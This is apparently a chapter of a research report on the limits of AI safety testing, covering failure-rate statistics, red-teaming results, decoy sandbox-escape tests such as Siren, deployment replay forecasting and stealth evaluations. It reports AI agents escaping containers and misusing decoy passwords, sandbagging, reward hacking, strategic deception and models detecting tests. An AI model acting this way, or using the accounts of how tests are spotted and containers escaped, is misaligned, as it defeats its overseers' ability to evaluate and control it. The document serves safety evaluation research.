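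Testers would need three billion clean trials to bring the bound down to one expected failure in a billion uses. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those trials would cost about $500 billion. Short conversations cost far less, but the long tasks in which an AI agent could do serious damage are expensive to test.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they began to rely on software to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a test of a single copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

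The two NASA researchers also asked whether finding and fixing bugs would reach the target faster. In an earlier experiment with six programs, one program still failed on about 1 input in 1,300 after six repairs. Extrapolating from its rate of improvement, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

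Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question by asking what an observer should expect next. If she starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same time again before its first failure. More generally, after a clean period t₀, the chance that it survives a further period t is

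t₀ / (t + t₀)

By this estimate, an AI system that has been used 10,000 times without a failure has an even chance of getting through the next 10,000 uses without one, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through the next billion.

An observer can be more confident than this only if she has other good evidence, such as a well-understood design or a long record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers of physical structures can also build in extra strength, but only if they know what kind of stress causes failure. Software tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so there is often no single stress to increase in a test. They concluded that no existing method could show in advance that complex software met the most extreme requirements.

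Very reliable software seems possible. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using many of them, and a developer can't learn this way about a failure that nobody would survive.

AI developers can run tests faster than aircraft engineers could in 1993, and thousands at a time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but thought this made other doubts more important, such as whether the software that runs the test and judges the results is trustworthy. They also objected to readers who had taken their earlier paper to set fixed numerical limits. What testers can show depends on the system and on the evidence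 they can collect about it. This also applies to AI, since a narrow system that sorts letters is much easier to vouch for than an agent with free access to a company's network.

### An adversary that chooses its moment

The arithmetic so far assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions can fail with an adversary. Littlewood and Strigini stressed the second assumption even for ordinary software, because a program that is reliable at one site may be unreliable at another.

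The 3/n bound limits how often a system misbehaves only in situations like those in the tests. The safe-to-dangerous shift guarantees that the tests left some situations out, and the bound doesn't limit what the system does in those. Similarly, a bank manager learns very little from 10,000 quiet nights about a burglar who is waiting for the guard to fall ill, because the guard was well on all of them, and another 10,000 such nights wouldn't help.

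The trials may not be independent either. Suppose every copy of a system behaves well until some public event occurs and misbehaves afterward. Ten thousand clean runs before the event are closer to one observation than to 10,000, because every copy followed the same rule. Butler and Finelli made a related point about ordinary software. If the chance of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing.

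The timing of failures also matters. People could deal with most of 300,000 failures one at a time if they were scattered at random over several years, but they might not be able to respond at all if the failures happened together. Copies of a model sometimes act together, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

Even a correct bound on the rate of failure wouldn't bound the harm. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters in a program with no aims, but an adversary who discovers it can use it right away, or wait until it would do the most damage.

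Testers use red teams to search for the worst situations instead of sampling ordinary ones, so one good attacker may be more informative than a million random trials. But a red team's attempts aren't a random sample, so testers can't use the rule of three to get a failure rate from them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on the pitfalls of comparing attack success rates, cites Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative evaluation. When a developer reports that a red team made 10,000 attempts and none succeeded, it is more useful to know who the attackers were than how many attempts they made.

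### When the attacker falls behind the target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much the attacker's ability matters by having language models try to jailbreak one another. They tested more than 600 pairs, using 22 attackers and 29 targets. The researchers had undone the attackers' safety training so that a refusal to take part wouldn't look like a lack of skill. For each pair, they recorded how often the attacker got harmful answers to 50 forbidden requests. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as a rough measure of general ability.

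More capable models were better attackers, in a nearly linear relationship, and were also harder to attack. Attacks became gradually less successful as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker (about 62%), and success fell quickly once the target was ahead. This suggests that the gap between attacker and target matters more than the attacker's ability alone.

The researchers fitted a curve to each target. For the typical target, it is

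ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73g − 0.79

where s is the attacker's success rate and g is the capability gap. To calculate g, they turned each exam score into odds (a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1), took the logarithm, and subtracted the target's figure from the attacker's. When the two are equal, g is zero and the formula gives a success rate of about 31%.

They then used the curve to forecast how human red-teamers would do, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. The formula again gives 31% against a model with the same score, about 7% against one that scores 96%, and less than 1% against one that scores 99%. The forecast treats a human as a language model with a particular exam score, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. The downward trend is more believable, since it appeared across most of the model families in the study.

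Four early Llama models, made by Meta, were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, and the researchers suspect that unusually heavy safety training explains it. If so, developers can make a model robust without making it smarter. The exam is also a crude measure of attacking skill. Attack success correlated most strongly with scores in social sciences such as psychology, which the researchers tentatively connect with persuasion. They also warned that a model trained specifically to attack might do far better than its exam score implies.

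OpenAI has since built such a model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an AI red-teamer that specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. They tested it on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people attacked AI systems. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers with a single attempt at each scenario, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans did. GPT-Red also found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

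Automated attackers quickly gained on human red-teamers. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered humans the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence, and the more than 500 participants in their competition collectively beat every defence they faced. GPT-Red's results came nine months later. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, and prompt injection is only one kind of attack. Still, it would be hard now to argue that a clean result from a human team shows a model is safe from prompt injection.

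If red-teamers succeed less often because a model has become too clever for people to trick, the model is also better protected against human criminals. But it may still have the same weak points, which a more capable attacker could find. Panfilov and colleagues expect better open models, which anyone can download and modify, to put existing systems at risk in this way. They recommend testing older systems again whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

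Like OpenAI's refusal rates, all these results concern outside attackers, so they provide little evidence about what a model would do for its own reasons.

### Help from an AI that nobody trusts

Testers could strengthen a weak red team by giving it a more capable AI. But the only AI capable enough may be the system under test, or one very like it, and the testers can't yet trust either to report honestly.

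An untrusted helper's successes would still be useful because people can check them. If it reports a hole in the container, testers can try to exploit it themselves. But if it reports finding nothing, there may be no hole, it may lack the skill to find one, or it may be hiding one to use later. Using the helper therefore worsens the original asymmetry, because it can find more flaws than people would, but its clean reports deserve less confidence than theirs.

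There is some evidence that models hold back when attacking themselves, though the reason may be innocent. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) tested AI agents that were asked to help attack themselves. The agents were good at explaining why a previous attack on them had failed. When asked to propose the next one, they sometimes refused, and the attacks they did propose were weaker than those of a separate attacker. Attacks worked best when the target explained the failures and another model proposed the attacks. The paper describes the weak proposals as consistent with sandbagging but not as a direct measure of intent. Developers train models not to write attacks, so the weak proposals may be a side effect of that training.

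Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage more directly in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether four leading models would undermine safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to help, but testers can see a refusal and find another helper. The team also reports that none of the models could reliably tell the test transcripts from records of real use, which makes it less likely that they behaved well because they had spotted a test. Leading models have become much more capable since the study came out in April 2026.

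A developer could use a rival company's model as the helper, on the theory that separately trained systems are less likely to share aims. The two models may still share blind spots. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, in the hope that one version would work when another failed. This improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two AI red-teamers trained on much the same text could easily miss the same flaw.

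If an AI helping the red team is holding back, training can also force it to try harder. Barnett and Thiergart think this works only where people can supply examples of the right answer, which is impossible for attacks that no human has thought of. This seems a little too pessimistic. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red whenever an attack succeeded, without having to show it examples of good attacks, and it ended up better than the human red-teamers. The method does require successes that can be recognised automatically and are harmless, which is easy to arrange when the attacks target simulated private data. If the task were to escape from a real container, the model would have to actually escape to earn a reward.

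### Asking people to spot the test

The researchers with AISI who described the safe-to-dangerous shift have proposed a way to use a human red team that avoids some of these problems. They want to know whether an AI about as capable as a human expert could tell a test from real use. Letting the AI explore a real deployment to find out would be unsafe, and it might sandbag anyway. Instead, they would have trusted people try to tell the difference, with whatever help those people can safely get from AI.

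Human testers would work in two kinds of setting without knowing which was which. One would imitate the developers' safety tests. The other would imitate real use, with coding tools, a computing cluster and internet access. These would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it's safe to give them to testers who aren't trying to cause harm. The testers would look for anything that gives the setting away, such as a tool that returns implausible results. If they couldn't tell the two settings apart, the researchers would take that as evidence that an expert-level AI couldn't either.

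The argument depends on the claims that the red team is better at this task than the AI would be and that the experiment is similar enough to what the AI will face.

The first claim is doubtful because language models already do some things better than people, such as inferring a surprising amount about who wrote a text, and why, from a small sample. The researchers respond by splitting the task into looking for clues and interpreting them. People would look for the clues, and a classifier built on the AI model itself would interpret them after training on labelled transcripts from both settings. This is safe because the model only sorts transcripts and takes no actions. The researchers also think an expert-level model is unlikely to be able to resist such training, so the classifier should be at least as good as the model at interpreting the clues.

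The researchers think the main gap is that an AI could use its reading skill to decide where to look next. In the experiment, a person explores first and the classifier sees the transcript only afterwards. The experiment would therefore underestimate a model that noticed a faint oddity in the first file it opened and then went straight to the conclusive evidence. The researchers say they have no strong evidence about whether models can do this.

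On the second claim, they list several ways in which the human task differs from the AI's. People have a sense of passing time, so they might notice that simulated users reply too quickly. They might also know that software in the test went out of use the day before, which a model trained months earlier couldn't know. Both differences help the people, making the test stricter than necessary. Testers could slow the replies down, or have a judge ask the red team to ignore clues that an AI wouldn't have. But people find it hard to forget what they have noticed, and a classifier can't be asked to ignore clues.

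The researchers argue that such mismatches between the human exercise and the AI's situation are less worrying than differences between tests and real use. A scheming AI would search for differences between a test and real use, whereas nobody is trying to exploit the mismatches in the human exercise, so they mostly add noise. This is a good point, but as the researchers acknowledge, the exercise won't reveal a strategy that an AI has and people can't try.

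Human experts' time is expensive, so the researchers suggest trying two cheaper versions of the exercise first. Developers could train a classifier on the opening instructions alone, which costs little and is completely safe. If the classifier can already spot the tests, they are too unrealistic to bother with. Next, a weaker model that is already in public use could explore the tests. This gives stronger evidence at a slight risk, but the weaker model probably isn't trying very hard to work out whether it is in a test. Commenters asked why developers couldn't instruct it to.

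A clean result would show only that one particular red team failed to find a problem. One commenter pointed out that developers can't predict the most realistic situation among a billion uses from a much smaller number of tests, and a patient AI could wait for that situation. The researchers agree that ruling out this one strategy isn't enough to show that a system isn't scheming. Their argument also assumes that the AI is a coherent agent. If a model is more like an actor that takes on different characters, it might happen to take on a harmful one after release, without recognising that it was no longer being tested.

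They don't claim that the method extends to systems far beyond human ability. They expect sufficiently superhuman AI to recognise tests, and doubt that anyone could put a bound on its test awareness without substantial progress on the hard parts of alignment. They think expert-level systems are worth the effort because developers will need trustworthy ones to help control more powerful successors. But real models are already better than experts at some tasks and worse at others, so "expert-level" is an awkward description of them. Before relying on the bound, developers would have to show that the model isn't better than experts at spotting tests.

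## Decoy opportunities and simulated use

A human red team can find a gap in a barrier, but it can't show what an AI system would do on finding the same gap. To learn that, testers have to present the system itself with a gap. They can do this with little risk by giving it what looks like a real chance to misbehave but leads somewhere harmless. Researchers call this a decoy opportunity, or a honeypot. Similarly, a shop manager might slip an extra £20 note into a till to see whether the cashier reports it, risking at most £20.

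Testers of AI agents usually put one test container inside another. AISI calls its version a "sandbox-within-a-sandbox" and uses it in SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can break out of a common type of container. As *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* explains, the text the model has to retrieve is in the outer layer, so the model can succeed only by escaping from the inner one. Siren, an evaluation Anthropic published in November 2026, uses the same arrangement to test whether a model will escape without being asked.

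### Siren

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine system maintenance jobs inside containers that Anthropic had weakened on purpose. Some of the jobs are impossible to finish from inside, and just outside the container is a password, a file or an imitation of an internet service that would help. The test has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 containers, which range from light separation between programs to complete virtual machines. Each container has a configuration error or a publicly known flaw that is easy to find, so a model's skill at hacking should hardly affect the result.

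The instructions tempt the model to leave without permitting it to. They might tell it to search everywhere, or stress that the job is urgent. Anthropic had Claude write and test these instructions, and AI judges rejected any that were unrealistic or authorised an exit. The whole setup runs inside a hardened outer container with no internet connection. Anthropic ran six of its models through the scenarios without the safeguards used in its products.

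The published results seem contradictory at first. Anthropic says its four recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) says the same models fell for the trap only 0.6–1.6% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 "went rogue" 12.7% of the time and Mythos 5 25.8%.

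Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Siren records whether a model looked at or tried to access anything outside, whether it used the decoy, and whether it used the decoy in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. The 21–32% is the rate of looking or trying to reach outside, while the lower figures for recent models are the rate of misaligned use. So the recent models looked outside fairly often but misused what they found in at most about 8% of those cases.

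In a typical case of misuse, the agent reads a password outside the container and uses it to run a command, after rationalizing that the task allows this. The researchers see this as a sign that the model puts its task ahead of safety. The agents in the summer's incidents behaved similarly.

Anthropic then added a description of the container and six rules to the models' instructions. For example, the rules forbid the model to use passwords unrelated to its task and require it to stop and report when it needs access it doesn't have. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the models then reached outside 68–96% less often. The recent models still did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, and Mythos 5 in nearly a quarter. This last figure counts a milder kind of behaviour than the 25.8%. If the rules cut Mythos 5's attempts by at least 68%, it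 must have been reaching outside in roughly three-quarters of scenarios or more before Anthropic added them.

A model that mostly stays inside once someone states the rules was probably not determined to get out, so much of the 21–32% looks like models misjudging what their job permitted. This is good news about the recent models, and it supports Anthropic's view that clearer instructions would have prevented its own incidents. It is weaker evidence about a system with aims of its own, which would have no reason to obey the rules when it thought it could get away with breaking them.

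Anthropic also tried giving the models a tool for reporting flaws in the container, which lowered the rate of reaching outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points. It also tested a filter that checks each command before it runs. The filter blocked the first command aimed at the decoy in 96–100% of misuse cases, but Anthropic had tuned it on those same cases. It also checked only terminal commands, so it did not cover some of the agents' file-reading tools. Developers also test monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, as Business Standard reports OpenAI did in October 2026.

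With the rules, the reporting tool and the filter together, misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Two of the models completed about nine percentage points fewer of the jobs they could have done from inside. If each model ran 1,700 scenarios once, the upper bound for a result of 0% is about 1 in 570 by the rule of three. That bound is too low, because the scenarios all come from 26 containers and aren't fully independent.

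### Why did the newer models misbehave less?

Anthropic had added examples of respecting boundaries to its training data, and scenarios on the same theme to its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The researchers don't think these additions fully explain the improvement in Mythos 5.2, whose use of the decoys fell during reinforcement learning.

The newer models also raised the possibility of a test more often in their written reasoning, in 43–67% of scenarios compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. Anthropic doesn't know whether the models stayed inside because they suspected a test or because training had made them both more careful and more suspicious.

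Some evidence suggests that suspicion of being tested isn't what keeps Claude within its limits. In *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), O'Rahilly says that other experiments at Anthropic unexpectedly found that Claude may respect limits better when it takes the situation to be real. OpenAI's comparison of tests with real coding work pointed the same way. If this holds for Siren, its rates overstate how often the models would misuse a real gap, and the improvement is more impressive because it came while suspicion was growing. But the finding comes from outside Siren and from models that don't seem to be hiding anything. A model that was waiting for a real opportunity would respect limits better when it suspected a test, and would have every reason to behave in the test as Claude does.

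### Replaying real conversations

Siren's scenarios are unusually tempting, so Anthropic warns that the rates don't estimate how often models misbehave in real use. In June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, described a method intended to produce such estimates. The researchers take conversations people have had with a model already in use, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply.

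An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. An AI grader with fixed instructions then counts how often each known kind occurs, and the researchers use these counts to forecast the rates after release. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic to check the forecasts.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they updated the method after the model's release. They analysed the three earlier releases in retrospect.

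The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Across 60 forecasts for three of the releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In 13 comparisons where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 12 times. Predictions based on a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already used in its safety reports, were correct seven times.

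Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, but the results didn't support this. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, though it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed noticeably. It is most useful when a new model differs from the old one, which is also when developers most need a forecast.

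The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns a shortcut that earns it credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues say that their audit would have found it before that model's release. Being able to find a behaviour evidently doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of how common it will be.

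To see where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own time in use. Only the replay had changed, so any difference from the real rates had to come from it. The replay caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Tools are particularly hard to replay because what they return often depends on things outside the conversation that have since changed. Williams and colleagues think better engineering can fix much of this.

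Models suspected a test about as rarely during replay as in real traffic, because almost everything they saw except the tools was real. Outsiders can use the method too. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were weaker but still informative.

Few safety evaluations include this kind of check against what later happened. The check is possible because everyone survives the misbehaviour it counts. A forecast about a one-time catastrophe can't be checked this way, because that would require releasing the model and risking the catastrophe.

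Ordinary conversations also contain few high-stakes moments, such as a chance for the model to copy itself out of a company's control. Replay puts a new model only into situations that an older one has already been in, so it rarely tests such moments. The 1.3 million conversations left out traffic from business customers, from developers who build on OpenAI's models, and from its coding tool Codex. This excluded many of the settings where an agent could do serious damage. The coding tasks that OpenAI later replayed for GPT-6 Astra were closer to those settings, but they too had first gone to earlier models, which had less ability to abuse them.

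The method can miss rare behaviour even when the situation does occur. Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour. Something that happened once in 100,000 replies would fall below it, yet would happen 10,000 times in a billion replies. They say that stress tests remain crucial for rare and extreme risks.

### Making the staging harder to spot

Stress tests need invented situations, and models often notice that they are invented. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one AI model plays an auditor who holds a made-up conversation with the model under test, and other models then judge the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two attempts to make these conversations more believable. A classifier checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. Anthropic's researchers also revised the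 opening scenarios by hand, adding specific names and background so that the auditor had less to make up.

Together, the two changes reduced how often Claude models recognised the test by a median of 47.3%. The revised scenarios alone reduced it by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%. These are relative reductions, so a model that had recognised 40% of tests would still recognise about 21%. Anthropic relied on what models said about being in a test. It expects the changes to reduce unspoken recognition as well but has no concrete evidence of how much.

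Several models took less unrequested initiative after the tests were made more realistic. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the decoys now came later and among duller material, and that some models had missed them, so the drop might not reflect better behaviour. A decoy subtle enough not to look staged may go unnoticed, so when a model leaves one alone, testers need to know whether the model noticed it. Siren partly avoids this difficulty by making its flaws easy to find, though that probably also makes them look more like a test.

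Other researchers change the model instead of the test. They find a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with recognising a test, then push the activity away from that pattern while the model works, a technique they call steering. They report the percentage by which they suppressed recognition.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a 2026 paper, gives a reason to distrust such percentages. It distinguishes a model's thought that someone is testing its ability to follow instructions from the thought that someone is testing its boundaries. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, complied more often when its reasoning contained the first thought than when it contained the second, by 24 to 46 percentage points depending on the steering. The link seems to be causal, because inserting such thoughts at the beginning of the model's reasoning changed its compliance in the expected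 direction for 10 of 11 versions.

A steering method could thus remove most of a model's thoughts about tests but leave those about boundaries. The suppression figure would be high, but the model would still behave better than usual. The result comes from one model and one dataset, though it agrees with OpenAI's finding that a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than whether it notices the test.

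Steering also changes the model being tested. If a steered model misbehaves, the steering may have caused it, since changing a model's internal activity can disturb more than the targeted belief. If it behaves well, the steering may have stopped it from mentioning tests without removing its suspicion that it is in one. Comparing the effect with that of steering in a random direction at the same strength would help with the first problem. The second is harder, because testers have less evidence of suspicion when a model no longer mentions tests.

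### The container around the container

A decoy in a nested container is harmless only if the outer container holds. The outer container is also a safety measure, and nobody has tested it against a system able to defeat it, so it raises the original problem again. The outer layer of SandboxEscapeBench has "no known vulnerabilities", which is the most any builder can claim, but the agents that reached Hugging Face got out through previously unknown flaws.

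The outer container has two advantages over an ordinary one. The system never has to do useful work through it, so testers can leave out connections that a working agent would need, as Anthropic did with the internet. A model that finds a password just past the inner barrier also has no task-related reason to go further. This would probably stop most of today's models, which are trying to complete tasks, but it wouldn't stop the kind of system the test is for, one that wants to get out.

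Realism also makes isolation harder. A convincing scenario has to return good results when the agent looks something up or installs a program, and the easiest way to do that is to connect it to something real. Each connection is a possible way out. Connections can also exist by accident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four of Anthropic's own incidents in which this happened, one more than the company had first disclosed.

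With systems like those of 2026, careful testers can probably manage this risk. They can isolate the outer container more strongly than the inner one and monitor the outer one for any activity, since nothing legitimate should be happening there. With a system that is superhuman at hacking, testing its disposition requires trusting a barrier, but the testers wanted to test its disposition because they didn't fully trust barriers. The decoy test is still safer than releasing the system untested, because release also removes the outer container, but it isn't safer than leaving the system switched off.

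### Whether the system believes it

The staged chance also has to be believable, but an agent can learn a surprising amount about its environment from inside a closed container. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a container on the institute's research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that knows it is running on an AI testing institute's computer can suspect a test even if the scenario contains no mistakes.

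Testers can clean up clues like these. Petri's designers distinguish them from clues in the scenario itself, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information, which testers can't remove without removing the temptation. This matters most for the largest temptations. An agent doing system maintenance might come across a stray password, so Siren's decoys are at least plausible. But an agent doesn't come across unsupervised control of a national power grid, and staging that well may cost more than any tester would spend. Decoys are most convincing when little is at stake, so developers have to extrapolate from low-stakes tests to the opportunities that worry them.

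Developers who catch a model taking decoys will want to train it to stop, but the training may teach it to recognise decoys instead. Siren's results fit either outcome, because after boundary training the newer models both misused the decoys less and suspected a test more. If a model has learned that a loose password next to a broken barrier usually means a trap, it will leave the password alone in Siren and also in most real cases, because it can't be sure they aren't traps. It may still misuse a real opportunity that doesn't look like any decoy it has met.

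As a precaution, developers can keep some kinds of decoy out of training and use them only for measurement. If a model trained on stray passwords also leaves an unlocked payment system alone, it has probably learned something more general than what a stray password looks like. But these reserved decoys become less informative with use, even if no model trains on them. Each time a developer sees a bad result, adjusts the training and tests again, the process favours models that pass those particular decoys. Anthropic now uses Siren's results in its release decisions, so it will face this pressure with every new model.

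### What a decoy can catch

Taking a decoy is strong evidence that a model is unsafe, even if the staging was imperfect. In Siren, Mythos 5 misused what it reached in about a quarter of scenarios. The same model had published the malicious package in Anthropic's hacking tests and caused most of the trouble in AISI's. Siren came after those incidents, so it didn't predict them, and what Anthropic had learned from them may partly explain the agreement. Still, a developer that had seen such a result before giving Mythos 5 access to a live connection would have had good reason to wait, and the test would have harmed nobody.

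Comparisons are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Anthropic ran the same scenarios with and without the rules, so differences in difficulty can't explain the drop, and a general suspicion of tests affects both conditions. The drop from around a quarter to about 2% would be useful to know about even if part of it came from the rules making the models more suspicious. Replay likewise gave its best forecasts when OpenAI used it to predict how one model would differ from another.

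Even if a system were much better than people at spotting tests and escaping from containers, its developers would learn a great deal from seeing it take a decoy, as long as the outer container held. If it left every decoy alone, they couldn't tell whether it was trustworthy or had recognised the decoys as tests.

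## Evidence from weaker systems and substitute tasks

Developers who can't tell why a system leaves decoys alone may still be able to show that it lacks the skill to defeat a safety measure and so couldn't do much harm if it tried. Its aims would then matter much less. Testing this directly would mean letting the system try, which is the dangerous trial developers want to avoid, so testers look for indirect evidence.

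Testers can get some evidence about a safety measure by running it against a system too weak to do irreversible harm even if the measure fails, then extrapolating to a stronger system. This assumes that results change smoothly as systems improve, so that the trend among weak systems continues through the strong one.

Alternatively, testers can keep the strong system and change the task. A substitute task is a harmless task whose result stands in for that of a dangerous task nobody can try. For example, someone who tries his best and still can't pick a cheap padlock probably can't open a bank vault. Substitute tasks rely on the assumptions that anything able to do the dangerous task could also do the harmless one, and that the system does its best.

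Substitute tasks are informative mainly when the system fails them. If a task is easy enough that every dangerous system would pass, some harmless systems will pass too, so a pass is only weak evidence of danger. Each task therefore stops being useful once ordinary models can do it, and testers need a harder one.

### Tests of stealth and situational awareness

The best-documented example comes from Google DeepMind. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues presented *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The paper presents sixteen tasks related to scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that a system's developers don't share. Five test stealth, the ability to get round oversight, and eleven test situational awareness, the ability to work out facts about one's own circumstances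 and use them.

In the stealth tasks, the model has an official job, a secret one and a monitor to evade. In one, it works as a personal assistant and has to make its user miss a meeting without leaving evidence in the emails or logs. In the situational-awareness tasks, the model runs as an agent on a computer and meets a limit it hasn't been told about. For example, a person has to approve its work every few actions, and the model can finish only by finding and editing the file that sets how often approval is required.

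Phuong and colleagues argue that ordinary workplace oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. In their view, an AI under similar oversight could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of roughly the top 5% of people. They therefore consider a model and its "immediate successors" incapable of such harm if the model passes fewer than four of the five stealth tasks or fewer than nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks. They admit that the exact thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

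None of the seven models tested came close. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two of the five stealth tasks. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, passed three of the eleven situational-awareness tasks. On the meeting task, Gemini 2.5 Pro never fully succeeded in 50 attempts and averaged 18 points out of 100, while the best human testers averaged 76.

The models did much better at sabotaging a hiring decision. People choosing between two candidates almost always picked the better one when they had no assistant or a neutral one. When an assistant was secretly working against them, they chose wrongly 35% to 56% of the time, and Gemini misled them at least as well as human researchers did. Phuong and colleagues suggest that the researchers told more outright lies, which sometimes backfired, and replied too slowly to have as much influence.

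The score of two out of five is also for a single model. Deep Think failed one stealth task that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed but passed another that Gemini had failed, so the models together had passed three. The human comparison is also rough, because only five people attempted the meeting task.

Later results are less reassuring about situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives scores of three out of eleven for situational awareness and one out of four for stealth. Three months later, the company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported a success rate of almost 100% on three situational-awareness tasks that no earlier model had solved consistently. In the original study, the best model had succeeded 15% of the time on one of these, the task about how often a person checks the agent's work, and no model had succeeded more than 1%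 of the time on either of the others. The company concluded that the new model was still below the alert level because it was inconsistent on the remaining tasks.

In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that the model was about as stealthy as Gemini 3.1 Pro and had stronger situational awareness. It could tell when it was being tested but couldn't get past the test's restrictions. The company published no scores for either ability, which makes the trend harder to follow.

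The claim that these models can't scheme successfully therefore depends increasingly on stealth, where Google DeepMind has seen little improvement. Google DeepMind relied on this claim when outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. It replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or situational awareness. That was reasonable in 2025, but it will no longer be a valid answer when a model passes the tests for those abilities.

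### The parts of self-replication

If a model copied itself onto computers outside its developers' control, the copy might be impossible to delete, so testing for this ability directly is a bad idea. AISI instead tests the steps in closed environments: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's files, starting the copy on another machine, and keeping it running. Over two years, the success rate of leading models on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60%. No one has tried the whole sequence on the real internet.

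Suppose that replication takes four steps and that a model has the same independent chance p of completing each. It then completes all four with probability p⁴, which is about 6 in a million when p is 5%, 13% when p is 60%, and 66% when p is 90%. Each extra percentage point in p adds less than a point to the chance of completing all four until p reaches about 63%, and more than a point after that. If real replication is anything like this, the full ability could arrive quickly after years of seeming remote, even though performance on each step improved steadily.

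The real chance could be lower than 13%. AISI's environments are simpler than the internet, where cloud companies check their customers' identities and security staff notice odd behaviour. The tests also measure each step separately, so they don't show whether a model can connect them. But the chance could also be higher, because a real system could retry a failed step, or run many copies at once and need only one to succeed. A 13% chance per attempt becomes a 75% chance over ten independent attempts. The tests are therefore good evidence that the danger has grown, but they give only a poor estimate of its size.

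### A model that fails on purpose

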